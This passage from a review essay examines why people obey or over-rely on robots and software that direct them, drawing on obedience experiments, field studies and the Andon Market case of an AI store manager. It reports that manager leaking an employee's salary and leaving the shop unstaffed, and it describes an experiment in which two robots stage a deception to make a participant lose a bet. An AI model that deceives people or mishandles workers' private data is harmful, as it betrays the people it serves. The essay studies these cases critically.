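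The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a robot leader could sway people more than a human leader does but less than a robot peer does. They still differ on whether putting a robot in charge increases or reduces its influence. The experiments also gave the robot its position in different ways. When Pepper was a helper, a human researcher ran the session and had in effect vouched for it, but when Pepper was the experimenter, no human was present to explain why a robot should decide what people earned. Saunderson suggested that legitimacy might explain the result, since social robots are still uncommon.

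This kind of persuasion is closer to reliance than renaming files is, because people changed their answers to questions on which they could earn or lose money. But a robot won't necessarily cause more overreliance in the role where it is more persuasive.

The measures from the labour-ward experiment show what is missing. A robot's rank might simply make people readier to say yes, which would lower c and leave d′, their ability to tell good advice from bad, as it was. Suppose the fitter has a d′ of 2 and no leaning either way. She accepts 84% of good assignments and 16% of bad ones. If the robot's promotion to supervisor shifts her c from 0 to −0.5, she accepts 93% of the good and 31% of the bad. The effect on 100 assignments depends on the robot:

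| Robot's accuracy | Errors before its promotion | Errors after its promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 good jobs refused, 2 bad ones accepted | 6 good jobs refused, 3 bad ones accepted |
| 60% | 10 good jobs refused, 6 bad ones accepted | 4 good jobs refused, 12 bad ones accepted |

Her extra obedience nearly halves her errors when the robot is accurate. When it is inaccurate, her total errors stay the same, but she carries out twice as many bad assignments, and those may be the more serious errors. Researchers can't tell these cases apart if they record only how often people yield.

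### Legitimacy as the missing condition

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, propose that power raises compliance when people accept it as legitimate. They ran three preregistered experiments with 431 participants in total. This means they recorded their plans before collecting the data and couldn't quietly choose whichever analysis worked best. CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, which has the same title, describes the design and its limits.

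In the first two experiments, either a robot or a human held power. The researchers presented that power as legitimate or illegitimate, or gave no explanation for it. They based legitimacy on competence and procedural fairness. In the pump workshop, for example, the robot might be in charge because it schedules better than anyone else, or because workers and managers agreed on a fair way to choose who schedules. Participants complied more with a robot whose power was legitimate than with one whose power was not.

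The third experiment gave no such explanations and let people form their own view of the leader in a more realistic collaboration. Participants saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one, and they complied with it less. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether the difference in legitimacy accounted for the difference in compliance. The method divides the total effect of having a robot leader into two parts:

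total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is how much lower people rate the robot's legitimacy than the human's, and b is how much compliance changes with each point of legitimacy when the type of leader stays the same. In an invented example, people rate the robot 0.8 points lower, and each point goes with a 5-point difference in compliance. Legitimacy then accounts for a 4-point drop in compliance (0.8 × 5). If the total drop is 5 points, other differences between the robot and the human account for the remaining point.

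Such an analysis assumes that nothing else affects both ratings and compliance. In the third experiment, the researchers did not control people's opinions of the robot, so someone who thought it was bad at the task could have rated it less legitimate and ignored it for that reason. The first two experiments are stronger on this point because the researchers varied the reasons for the leader's power.

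Competence is an awkward way to vary a robot's legitimacy in an experiment. If a fitter learns that the robot is in charge because it schedules best, she has a reason to accept its rank and also a reason to believe its next assignment is right. Fairness separates the two better, since choosing a leader fairly doesn't necessarily imply that the leader is right about the work. An effect of fairness would therefore be more useful for distinguishing obedience from overreliance.

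The setting was also narrow. Participants decided how to divide resources under uncertainty, on a continuous scale, in a web-based simulation with a virtual robot. Power mostly meant leading, making the final decision and controlling bonuses. According to CHI 2026 map, the paper also acknowledges that the researchers changed legitimacy only weakly. Compliance changed more clearly than some attitudes did. The results apply less directly to jobs where safety rules or company policy determine whether someone may refuse, or where one robot coordinates a large team.

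Legitimacy could explain why the human experimenter got more obedience than the Nao, and why Pepper lost influence when it seemed to have appointed itself. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and may not accept its right to punish. *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* (Juenke, Petri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar role for legitimacy when the leader is software.

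In an experiment by Agrawal and Williams (2018), a robot acting as a guard at a building's exit told people to go another way. About 60% complied, although nobody had told them that the robot had any right to direct them. They may have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there. If so, people sometimes assume that a robot has authority without being told so, and they can end up obeying one that has none.

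A robot can also gain legitimacy from the person it resembles. Chang and colleagues describe an android, built to look like a famous professor, that got participants to take a USB key from a hidden box and shred documents. The effect depended on whether participants knew of the professor's achievements and found the robot credible. The orders were objectionable, but participants may have understood what they were doing, so the experiment is better evidence of obedience than of overreliance.

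If Cao and colleagues are right, a company could make workers more likely to follow a robot by introducing it fairly and explaining why it is in charge, but this wouldn't improve the robot's assignments. A fitter who accepts the pump robot's authority would be more likely to follow its good assignments and to run the faulty press, unless the company had explained when to doubt the robot.

### Cooking with the wrong ingredient

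*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) came closer to testing overreliance, because the robot made mistakes that participants could recognise. Participants prepared two recipes at a mock stove while a robot arm passed them the ingredients. The arm looked nothing like a person, and a screen beside it showed the recipe.

Karli and colleagues had a robot act as a supervisor for some participants and a subordinate for others while they cooked. The supervisor told people what to do at each step and handed over ingredients without being asked. The subordinate said it was still learning and waited for people to ask for each item. The robot gave everyone a mushroom instead of sausage in one recipe and a courgette instead of spinach in the other. The researchers recorded whether people cut up the wrong ingredient or put it in the pot.

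People cooked with a wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor robot and in none of 35 with the subordinate robot. Eight of the nine cases occurred in the first recipe, when the robot said nothing about its error. Those eight people were slightly more than half of the 15 in the analysis who worked with the supervisor.

That proportion is probably too high. Karli and colleagues excluded five people who had worked with the supervisor but hadn't rated it as having much authority, and these may have been the people most likely to refuse. If all five used only the right ingredients, the figure for the first recipe falls from 8 of 15 to 8 of 20, still well above the 0 of 17 with the subordinate. The experiment is small, but chance would produce a gap this large only about four times in 1,000, so the difference is worth taking seriously.

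Four of the nine people hadn't noticed the mistake. They said afterwards that the courgette looked like spinach or that they hadn't been thinking about it much. They could have checked the screen, so this is overreliance, of the kind that Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. The other five noticed the mistake and said so. One asked "what if it is wrong" but went ahead anyway. Karli and colleagues conclude that the urge to obey overpowered these people's own thinking. But the five may have supposed that the robot knew of a substitution or had a newer recipe, in which case they too relied on it too much. An interviewer could have distinguished these explanations by asking the five which ingredient they thought was correct when they used the wrong one.

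The two robots differed in more than rank. The subordinate warned people that it was still learning and hadn't learned these recipes, while the supervisor sounded like an expert. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people to presume that the supervisor was always right. Participants with the subordinate had also just asked for sausage by name, so a mushroom clearly wasn't what they had ordered. In the example that Karli and colleagues illustrate, the supervisor told the participant to add sausage but handed over a mushroom, so anyone who cooked the mushroom was using what it had delivered but disobeying its instruction. The correct ingredients were out of reach, so people could do little except wait or complain.

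Trust scores help a little to choose between these explanations. After the first recipe, the supervisor's average was 63 out of 100 and the subordinate's was 58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Behaviour therefore differed greatly without a clear difference in trust, as one would expect if rank or the routine of the task mattered more than belief. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

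In the second recipe, the robot admitted its error after three seconds, then either promised to do better or explained that its vision system sometimes confuses foods of the same colour. Only one person cooked with the wrong ingredient, and Karli and colleagues suggest that the admission stopped the others from doing the same. But everyone had also seen the robot make a mistake in the first recipe and may have been watching more closely. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every participant worked with the silent robot first.

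People also trusted the robot more after the second recipe than after the first, by 9.9 points for the supervisor and 3.8 for the subordinate. A promise raised trust by 9.2 points and an explanation by 4.5. The robot had made one mistake in each recipe, and nothing suggested that it would make fewer in a third. A supervisor that apologises well could therefore regain people's trust without becoming more reliable. Part of the increase may reflect familiarity, because no group cooked a second recipe with a robot that stayed silent.

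### More compliance with less perceived authority

Chang and colleagues tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour alone, without giving it a title or having a person introduce it. They began with a common experimental method in which a hidden person controls the robot while participants believe it acts by itself. The operator has to keep the robot from seeming so clever or human that participants become suspicious. Chang and colleagues interviewed 11 researchers about how they do this. All of them limited what the robot could say, six kept its delays short and regular, three limited what it seemed to perceive, and two kept its movements consistent.

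The team then designed a Pepper robot that did the opposite. It held open-ended conversations, reacted after random delays, moved at uneven speeds and detected what people were doing without looking at them. In an online experiment, 942 participants watched videos of the robot, and the researchers counted how many of its requests the participants complied with.

People complied more with the robot that behaved in these ways, but rated its authority lower. If perceived authority makes people comply, something else about the behaviour must have more than offset the effect of the lower ratings. Participants may have thought that the robot was highly capable, or they may have been obeying a person they imagined was controlling it and watching them.

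For the same reason, asking workers whether they regard a robot as an authority may not reveal how far they will follow it. If the pump robot chats fluently and seems to know everything that happens on the floor, the fitter might do as it says while insisting that it isn't her boss. But the requests in the videos were ones an authority figure might make, and complying with them didn't involve choosing between a right and a wrong answer, so the increase in compliance is not yet evidence of overreliance. People may also behave differently towards a robot in the same room.

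### A manager robot and its struggling partner

Wright, Dang and Sebo (2025), in *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off*, found that a manager's title gives a robot only limited power. In their study, 50 people built towers of cardboard blocks. A small robot called Alex was the manager and told participants which tower to build. Another robot, Kit, fetched the blocks and made planned mistakes. The researchers controlled both robots from another room. They told participants that the robots might give instructions, but did not say whether people had to obey.

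Everyone built the towers in the order that Alex directed. Alex also gave three instructions that undermined Kit, and these met with much more resistance:

| Kit's mistake | Alex's instruction | Share who complied |
|---|---|---|
| Brought a block of the wrong colour | Fetch the right block yourself | 56% |
| Got stuck pushing a block against a wall | Pick Kit up and move it back | 16% |
| Rammed the tower and drove in circles | Turn Kit off and finish alone | 30% |

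Wright and colleagues expected compliance to fall as the instructions became more severe, but compliance was lowest for the middle one. Another seven people took the trapped block without touching Kit. If they are counted as following the instruction, compliance with it rises to 30%, the same as for turning Kit off. People may therefore have been reluctant to handle a robot at all, as Wright and colleagues suggest.

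The robots' relationship also affected how participants behaved. Half met an Alex and a Kit that had trained together and spoke warmly of each other, while the other half met two robots that had never worked together. Participants carried out 25% of the undermining instructions in the friendly condition and 43% in the neutral one (p = 0.035). When Kit got stuck, 11 of the 25 people in the friendly condition helped it, compared with 4 of 25 in the neutral one. Of the 15 people who eventually turned Kit off, five apologized to it.

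Refusing Alex may have been poor judgement. Kit had brought the wrong block, and a robot that is driving in circles and knocking down a tower should probably be turned off. Many participants ignored reasonable instructions because they sympathised with Kit or thought it would learn with encouragement. If Alex's instructions were the better way to finish the tower, those refusals were false rejections, and the friendlier robots led to more of them. People who complied may have done so because they could see that Kit was in the way, not because a manager told them to.

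## What the robot's body, manner and numbers add

The software that sends the fitter to bench 4 in the pump workshop could use a text message instead of a robot. But if workers follow a robot more readily than a message, the same mistakes could do more harm when they come from the robot. Researchers have compared robots with screens, computers and people, and have varied how robots look and behave. Like the obedience experiments, most of these studies measured compliance, not false acceptance.

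### The same robot in the room and on video

In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2008), people moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a video display. They readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to follow its odd instruction to throw books away when it was physically present. Because a flat picture can make a robot's gestures hard to read, the researchers also tested a version with extra three-dimensional information, and the difference remained.

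Most people would not choose to throw a book away, but participants may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to, as with the orange juice in Salem and colleagues' experiment. We can't call the extra compliance false acceptance without knowing whether the books belonged in the bin.

*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. The survey assessed the direction of the effects qualitatively, so it doesn't show how large the difference is. It will also be too favourable if researchers publish positive results more often.

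The robot's body made no clear difference to the labour-ward clinicians or to the people renaming files. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) had a coach urge participants to continue with a radar-image search like the one described earlier. The coach was a person, a Nao or a modified robot vacuum cleaner, and was either beside the participants or on live video from the next room. The researchers expected people to comply more with a coach in the room, but its physical presence had only a weak effect.

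Their first study had ten people in each condition, so 20 people had a robot coach in the room and 20 had one on video. With groups of 20, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) studied offers instead of instructions. A person or a robot, in the room or on a screen, offered people a cookie, either alone or with $2 that might make them suspect a catch. In an analysis in the appendix, physical presence made people more likely to accept the person's offer but not the robot's.

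A robot's body could also distract people. In an experiment by Powers and colleagues, people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than of one with a virtual robot. The researchers suggested that the novelty of the real robot had distracted the participants. In the workshop, a fitter who is watching the robot might miss the note on the press.

### Height and apparent purpose

In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) found signs that people comply less with a taller robot, although they tend to comply more with taller people. The robot was a service table on wheels, built from stackable modules so that its height could be changed from 95 to 132 cm without altering the rest of the design. Each of 44 students finished a short computer task and heard that the experiment was over. While the student waited for course credit, the table drove in carrying a tablet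 with an invitation to answer 300 more questions. The student could stop after every 25.

Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one. Similar numbers picked up the tablet (17 of 22 with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one), so height seems to have affected how long people continued more than whether they began. The statistical evidence is borderline. Faber and colleagues report p = 0.05, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.052.

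The students felt less discomfort with the short robot, but they did not rate it as more competent. They may therefore have done more for it because they felt more at ease, not because they trusted its judgment more. The request was harmless and voluntary and had no wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow a short robot's bad instructions more often. It does suggest that a designer could increase compliance without giving workers any reason to think the robot is right.

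A robot's apparent purpose may matter more than its size. ISPR's *Study*, a news item from the International Society for Presence Research, reports more results from Booth's experiment at the locked dormitories. Students who were alone let the plain robot in 19% of the time, compared with about 80% when it looked like a food-delivery robot. The disguise gave them a reason for the request but no proof that the robot was authorised to enter. Letting the robot in is closer to false acceptance than answering a questionnaire is, because opening the door could compromise the building's security.

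### An expressive robot that drops an egg

A robot's manner can change how people judge its mistakes. In the kitchen experiment in *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), a humanoid called BERT2 handed people polystyrene eggs for an imaginary omelette. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot and then chose one for the job. The expressive version asked whether people were ready for each egg. When it dropped one, it looked sad, apologised and warned that it would try a different way of handing over the next.

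| Version of the robot | Chosen for the job, out of 21 | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, no mistakes | 6 | 2.57 |
| Silent, dropped an egg | 0 | 2.00 |
| Expressive, dropped an egg | 15 | 2.66 |

People preferred the expressive robot although working with it took about 50% longer. Fifteen chose it and six chose the error-free robot, but this preference is somewhat uncertain because a split at least that uneven would arise about 8% of the time if people liked the two equally. The evidence that expressiveness helped after a mistake is stronger, since nobody chose the silent robot that dropped an egg. However, the two robots that made mistakes differed in several ways, and participants may have valued the chance to say when they were ready more than the apology or the sad face.

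People trusted the expressive robot about as much as the one that made no mistakes, so its manner may have offset the effect of the dropped egg on their trust. This is a possible warning about overreliance, but dropping an egg is an obvious mistake and involves no instruction that people must decide whether to follow. Hamacher and colleagues did not test whether people would follow more wrong instructions from an expressive robot.

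The expressive robot also asked participants whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. Several felt uncomfortable saying no, and one said yes but chose the error-free robot on the questionnaire. This could matter for a robot that learns from people's feedback. If the pump robot apologises for a bad assignment and asks whether the next one was all right, a fitter who feels sorry for it may say yes even if the assignment was poor, leaving the mistake in the robot's records.

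According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, varying a robot's tone between playful and factual made no significant difference to compliance on its own, but people complied more when the tone suited the seriousness of the task. Faber and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Moshkina in which people responded earlier and faster to an evacuation request when the robot seemed nervous and afraid. Seeming afraid might save lives in a real fire, but it would also make people quicker to follow a wrong instruction if the robot's smoke sensor were faulty.

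### The same estimates from a robot, a computer and a person

In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) tested whether people give a robot's judgement more weight than the same judgement from another source. Participants saw two dots flash one after the other on a line and tried to reproduce the distance between them. They then saw a partner's estimate and could move their answer towards it. The researchers measured influence as the weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

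Some of the 75 participants believed their partner was a humanoid robot called iCub, some believed it was a computer, and some believed it was another person. The same algorithm produced the partner's estimates in all three groups, and no participant learned how accurate they or their partner were.

| Supposed partner | Average influence | Fitted value at the start | Fitted value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
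| Robot | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Computer | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Person | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The robot had more influence than the computer or the person, especially at the start. Zonca and colleagues attribute this to what people already believed about robots. Participants could not see their partner during the task, so the robot's presence then can't explain the difference. Meeting the robot beforehand might explain some of it. iCub had greeted the robot group, followed their faces with its gaze and pointed at a tablet, while the other groups had met nobody.

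The extra influence was not overreliance. Participants' estimates were off by about 20% of the distance on average, and the partner's by about 10%. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be too long or too short, the best weight to give the partner is approximately:

best weight = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (partner's error)²] = 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.8

All three groups gave the partner too little weight, and the robot group came closest to the best weight. If the partner's average error had been 40%, the best weight would have been only 0.2, and people who still gave the robot 0.35 would have relied on it too much.

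Zonca and colleagues also report that the robot's advantage over a human partner was largest among people whose first estimate was far from their partner's. They suggest that people took a large disagreement with the robot as a sign that they should listen to it. This would be worrying in a workshop, where an assignment may seem strange because it is wrong. But the evidence that the advantage grew with disagreement is weak. The robot had 16 points more influence than a human partner after a large first disagreement and 8 points more after a small one. Comparing those two gaps directly, using the published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.3.

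People relied more on the robot's estimates than on a human partner's, although in the obedience experiments they generally obeyed humans more. Both results can be true because the obedience experiments tested whether people would keep doing a tedious task under pressure, while this one tested whose estimate they would use when unsure of their own. People might well think a robot measures distances better than a person and still find it easier to refuse a robot.

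### Several robots that agree

A robot's advice may carry more weight if other robots agree with it. *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) summarises an experiment by Salomons and Scassellati in which participants matched a word to one of six pictures. They gave a first answer, saw the answers of three robots and then gave a final one. When the robots all agreed, participants changed their answers to match. Zonca and colleagues report that other attempts to reproduce human conformity with robots have had mixed results.

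People may conform because they think the group knows better or because they don't want to stand out. The first reason can mislead them if the robots share their information. Suppose each of three robots is right about 70% of two-way choices, while a fitter is right about 75%, and her errors are independent of theirs. If the robots judge independently and all disagree with her, they are right about 81% of the time, so she should switch. If all three read the same schedule, their agreement adds no evidence, and they are right in only about 44% of their disagreements with her, so she should keep her own answer. Several robots in a workshop are quite likely to work from one schedule, but a worker who sees them agree may count each one as independent evidence.

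Robots can also affect people by leaving them out. Heimann Saadon and colleagues describe an experiment by Erel and colleagues in which two robots tossed a ball mostly to each other. People who felt excluded later complied more with a request from another person. Since the request didn't come from the robots, a belief that the robots knew better can't explain their compliance.

Heimann Saadon and colleagues tested what happens when two robots seem to conspire. Their 48 participants bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. A lamp-like robot played the dealer, and another recommended a card in each round. For half of the participants, the adviser was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round. The two robots then turned to each other and celebrated as the participant lost everything.

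Only one participant in each group of 24 tested the adviser's recommendation. Following the last tip was not clearly a mistake, because nine correct tips out of nine suggest an accuracy of at least about 66%, while a blind guess would be right a third of the time. Someone who could follow the shuffled cards had better information than that. But an adviser working with the dealer can give correct tips when little is at stake and a wrong one when the bet is large, so a good record is a less useful guide.

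Afterwards, 16 of the 24 people who had received the wrong tip said that the robots had worked together to deceive them, while two called it a simple mistake. This group also had more negative attitudes towards robots in general. The experiment can't show how much of this came from the apparent conspiracy, because no group received a wrong tip without the celebration. It also didn't include another round to test whether people would still follow the adviser. The evacuation experiments suggest that people may follow a robot again even after noticing its mistake.

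### When a body might matter

The mixed findings may be compatible if a robot's body affects people only under certain conditions, possibly when they are unsure what to do. This is an inference from experiments that differ in many ways, and none tested it directly. Zonca and colleagues cite evidence that people usually conform to robots only when they are unsure. Clinicians know how to run a ward, and people renaming files know what each name should be, so a robot's body can do little to change what they think is right. Someone whom a robot has asked to throw away a book may be much less sure. Haring and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation less well, because the coach's presence had only a weak effect even though participants received ambiguous feedback on a difficult task.

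The risk of complying may matter too. People have little reason to question a harmless request, so a pleasant robot may persuade them to do more. When complying is risky, they may look for a reason to trust the request, such as the food-delivery disguise. Experience with the robot could also reduce the effect. In Zonca and colleagues' experiment, the robot's lead over the computer narrowed over 66 estimates from about 11 points to 6, even though participants never learned which partner was accurate.

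If this is right, the pump robot's body would have the most effect on a new fitter who doesn't know the presses, and the least on an experienced one who has just read the note. But the new fitter also gains the most from following the robot when its assignments are good. Of the studies described here that compared a robot with a screen or computer, only the labour-ward study counted good and bad instructions separately, and its participants were experts.

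## Workers directed by robots or software: reliance, pressure and law

The clinicians in the labour-ward experiment refused a recommendation by clicking a button, without penalty. At work, a person who refuses an assignment can lose time, pay or a supervisor's good opinion, so she may follow one that she believes is wrong. Field researchers have trouble distinguishing this from overreliance because they see what people do but seldom know whether each instruction was right. They have also studied software far more than robots.

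### What a refusal costs

Suppose the fitter has read the note on the press and thinks there is an 80% chance that it seats bearings badly. Fitting them by hand takes ten minutes longer, and the robot logs the delay against her. If she refuses the assignment and the press turns out to be sound, her supervisor will reprimand her, which she dislikes as much as losing another 30 minutes. If she runs the press and the bearings are loose, she loses only 15 minutes on average, because most failures appear months later at a customer's plant. Her expected costs in minutes are:

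cost of refusing = 10 + 0.20 × 30 = 16

cost of following = 0.80 × 15 = 12

She runs the press, although she thinks the robot is probably wrong. Given these consequences, refusing is better for her only if she is at least 89% sure that the press is faulty. But if the company would lose 300 minutes of work from a bad batch and ten from a refusal, it would want her to refuse whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 3%.

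An observer would record a false acceptance. But if the company stopped logging the extra ten minutes, the cost of refusing would fall to 6, and she would refuse even though her opinion of the robot had not changed. If she still ran the press when refusing cost her nothing, overreliance would be a better explanation.

### Field studies of software that directs people

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management. The physicians and radiologists got suggestions from software but made the final decision themselves. The bank staff had to explain the software's decisions to refuse loans. In management, software scheduled work or made recommendations that became the expected course of action.

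That last arrangement shows why a formal right to refuse may give workers little real choice. Even when a recommendation is officially optional, a worker who doesn't follow it has to justify herself if colleagues and managers expect everyone to comply. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem, accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain answerable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the software. Such a worker could be blamed for a bad result whether or not she followed the software.

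The interviews help explain these pressures, but they don't show how often anyone followed a wrong instruction. Only five of the 16 participants worked in management, and all the systems were software. Lee and colleagues also cite research on warehouse workers who played "work games", subverting the metrics while appearing to comply. They note concerns about overreliance in hospitals, but also that it has been hard to get clinicians to accept decision-support systems. Field evidence on software therefore includes hidden resistance and disuse as well as overreliance.

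There is much less evidence about robots. The labour-ward pilot was very small, and the warehouse research concerns algorithms and metrics. None of the field studies described here counted how often employees accepted good and bad instructions from a robot.

### Shop staff and delivery robots in Seoul

The closest fieldwork is on robots that collect food from shops. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two Seoul districts where delivery robots had operated for at least 18 months. They walked alongside the robots, interviewed owners and staff at 15 businesses, and spoke informally with more than 30 other people who used the same streets.

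The robots created work for the shops. A human courier comes in to pick up an order, but staff had to carry food outside and load it into the robot. They also entered preparation times, acknowledged the robot's arrival and confirmed the delivery in a separate app that wasn't connected to the shop's till. If an order was too big for one robot, they split it and called another.

When staff were slow, the app kept sending alerts, and sometimes the platform called the shop. The platform also recorded how quickly shops responded. One worker, alone at the counter, reported being unable to keep up with the vibrating and flashing. A worker in that position may load the robot while a customer waits, even without believing that the robot's order is more important. The worker would be complying under pressure, and alerts sent at the wrong time would have the same effect.

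Some owners refused all robot orders during busy periods. Cheon and Shin attribute this to the owners' knowledge of the daily rhythm of their shops, and it may have been a sensible way to use the robots. But an employee whose phone is already beeping may not be as free to refuse as an owner who can switch off robot orders. Even for owners, social ties could make refusing awkward. One said it had been hard to decline the robot company's proposal because its employees were regular customers.

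People in the street usually gave way to the robots too. The robots honked or asked to pass when a person blocked them, but drove silently round dogs, signs and other robots. Stepping aside takes a pedestrian very little effort and gives almost no indication of whether she trusts the robot's judgement.

One clue about reliance from the fieldwork is that people who worked near the robots every day knew the robots' limits in some detail. A security guard, for example, said they couldn't see sideways and had trouble at corners. Lee and See would call this trust with high specificity, and it seems to have come from watching the robots fail as well as succeed.

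The other clue suggests overtrust. Human operators in ordinary clothes followed the robots, dealt with technical failures and tried to stay out of sight. The robots would have seemed to work unaided to anyone who didn't notice the operators. Cheon and Shin did not test whether this made people overestimate the robots, but workers can hardly learn how often a machine fails if someone fixes it before they notice. The same could happen in the pump workshop if a supervisor corrected the robot's assignments each morning before the fitters saw them.

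### Wikipedia editors who pushed back

People can resist software with authority over them when they have somewhere to take their objections. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study by Ostern, Thatcher and colleagues, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, of the introduction of ClueBot in 2010. ClueBot automatically removes vandalism from Wikipedia. At the time it caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but it could also overrule people who had meant no harm.

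The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders during ClueBot's approval process. Editors could not change the program, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do. In response, the developers refined ClueBot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Hill reports that its error rate fell over time.

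The article presents this as a lesson about workers, but the editors were volunteers with no pay to lose, and they argued in public alongside others with the same complaint. They also knew whether their own edits were vandalism, so they could recognise a mistake at once. ClueBot judged finished work rather than telling anyone what to do next. These conditions made it easier for the editors to object than it would be for a fitter who has a minute to decide about a press. The study is good evidence that an appeal process can improve a program, but it doesn't show that employees would use one if their supervisor kept a record of who had complained.

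### Andon Market

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, a software manager called Luna directs human employees through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built Luna on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The shop shows what can happen when software gives people instructions for months and makes frequent mistakes, but it is not evidence about robots because Luna has no body.

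The shop opened on 1 April 2026. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which draws on Time magazine and Andon Labs' own announcement, reports that the lab gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the products, set the opening hours and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human approved in advance.

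Luna was especially bad at managing those schedules. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, relaying a New York Times report, adds that Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute requests that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel and often messaged staff late at night.

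The staff noticed these problems and compensated for them. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Pirate Wires, an online publication, quoted another employee who called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Neither employee seems to have relied on Luna too much. They often saw its mistakes, and they apparently risked little by disagreeing with it, as it was very lenient.

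Luna's order of 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet is harder to judge. The surplus 999 ended up on the shop floor. Since Luna can't move stock, an employee presumably put them there, but it is unclear from the reports whether anyone objected. The employee may have relied too much on Luna, or may have noticed the mistake and gone along with it because doing so was easy and would harm nobody.

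Staff also sometimes could not act without Luna even when they knew what to do. The Next Web describes a visit in June by two digital psychiatry researchers who wanted to buy mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop had no authority to take any form of payment. The sale took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Time's headline, in Perrigo (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributes the dismissal to Claude, but people at the lab played a large part in it. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. In the meantime, it had issued warnings and arranged extra training.

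The lab eventually told Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after the lab asked it to think more carefully about the employee's fit. Human staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

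The follow-up question may have influenced the answer, because asking again after hearing "formal warning" can easily suggest that a warning isn't enough. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. The lab's staff may therefore have thought dismissal was justified before Luna recommended it, in which case their approval wouldn't show that they deferred to the software.

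Andon Labs says that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time and that most models would have made the same decision. The Next Web names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the lab replayed the scenario with seven models. This could show that the recommendation didn't depend on one model, but the lab would have to leave out the human questions to show that it didn't depend on the prompting.

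In July, when Luna was running on a different model, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue". Apparently, Luna failed to act without a prompt under more than one model and with more than one employee.

Saying that the software fired someone can hide who was responsible. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, reports an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which treating AI agents as fellow employees shifted accountability away from people and lowered the quality of review. In their survey of 1,261 human-resources and finance managers, 31% said they already described AI as a teammate or employee. At Andon Market, the lab formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so legally the lab ended the employment.

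### What European law lets a worker question

An ordinary company may not check every message its software sends to workers. Several European Union laws address parts of this problem, but most of them place duties on companies and give little to the workers themselves.

| Law | When it applies | What a worker can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (2024) | High-risk duties for workplace systems from 2 December 2027 | Ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect her |
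| Platform Work Directive (2024) | Member states must adopt national rules by 2 December 2026 | Ask a platform to explain and review its automated decisions |
| Machinery Regulation (2023) | From 20 January 2027 | Nothing specific to an instruction |
| Workplace safety directive (1989) | Already in national law | Leave her workstation in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger |

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to allocate tasks based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits. This probably covers a robot that assigns jobs using records of how fast each person works, like the one with the outdated figure for worker A, but it may not cover a robot that sends each job to whoever is free. The Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk.

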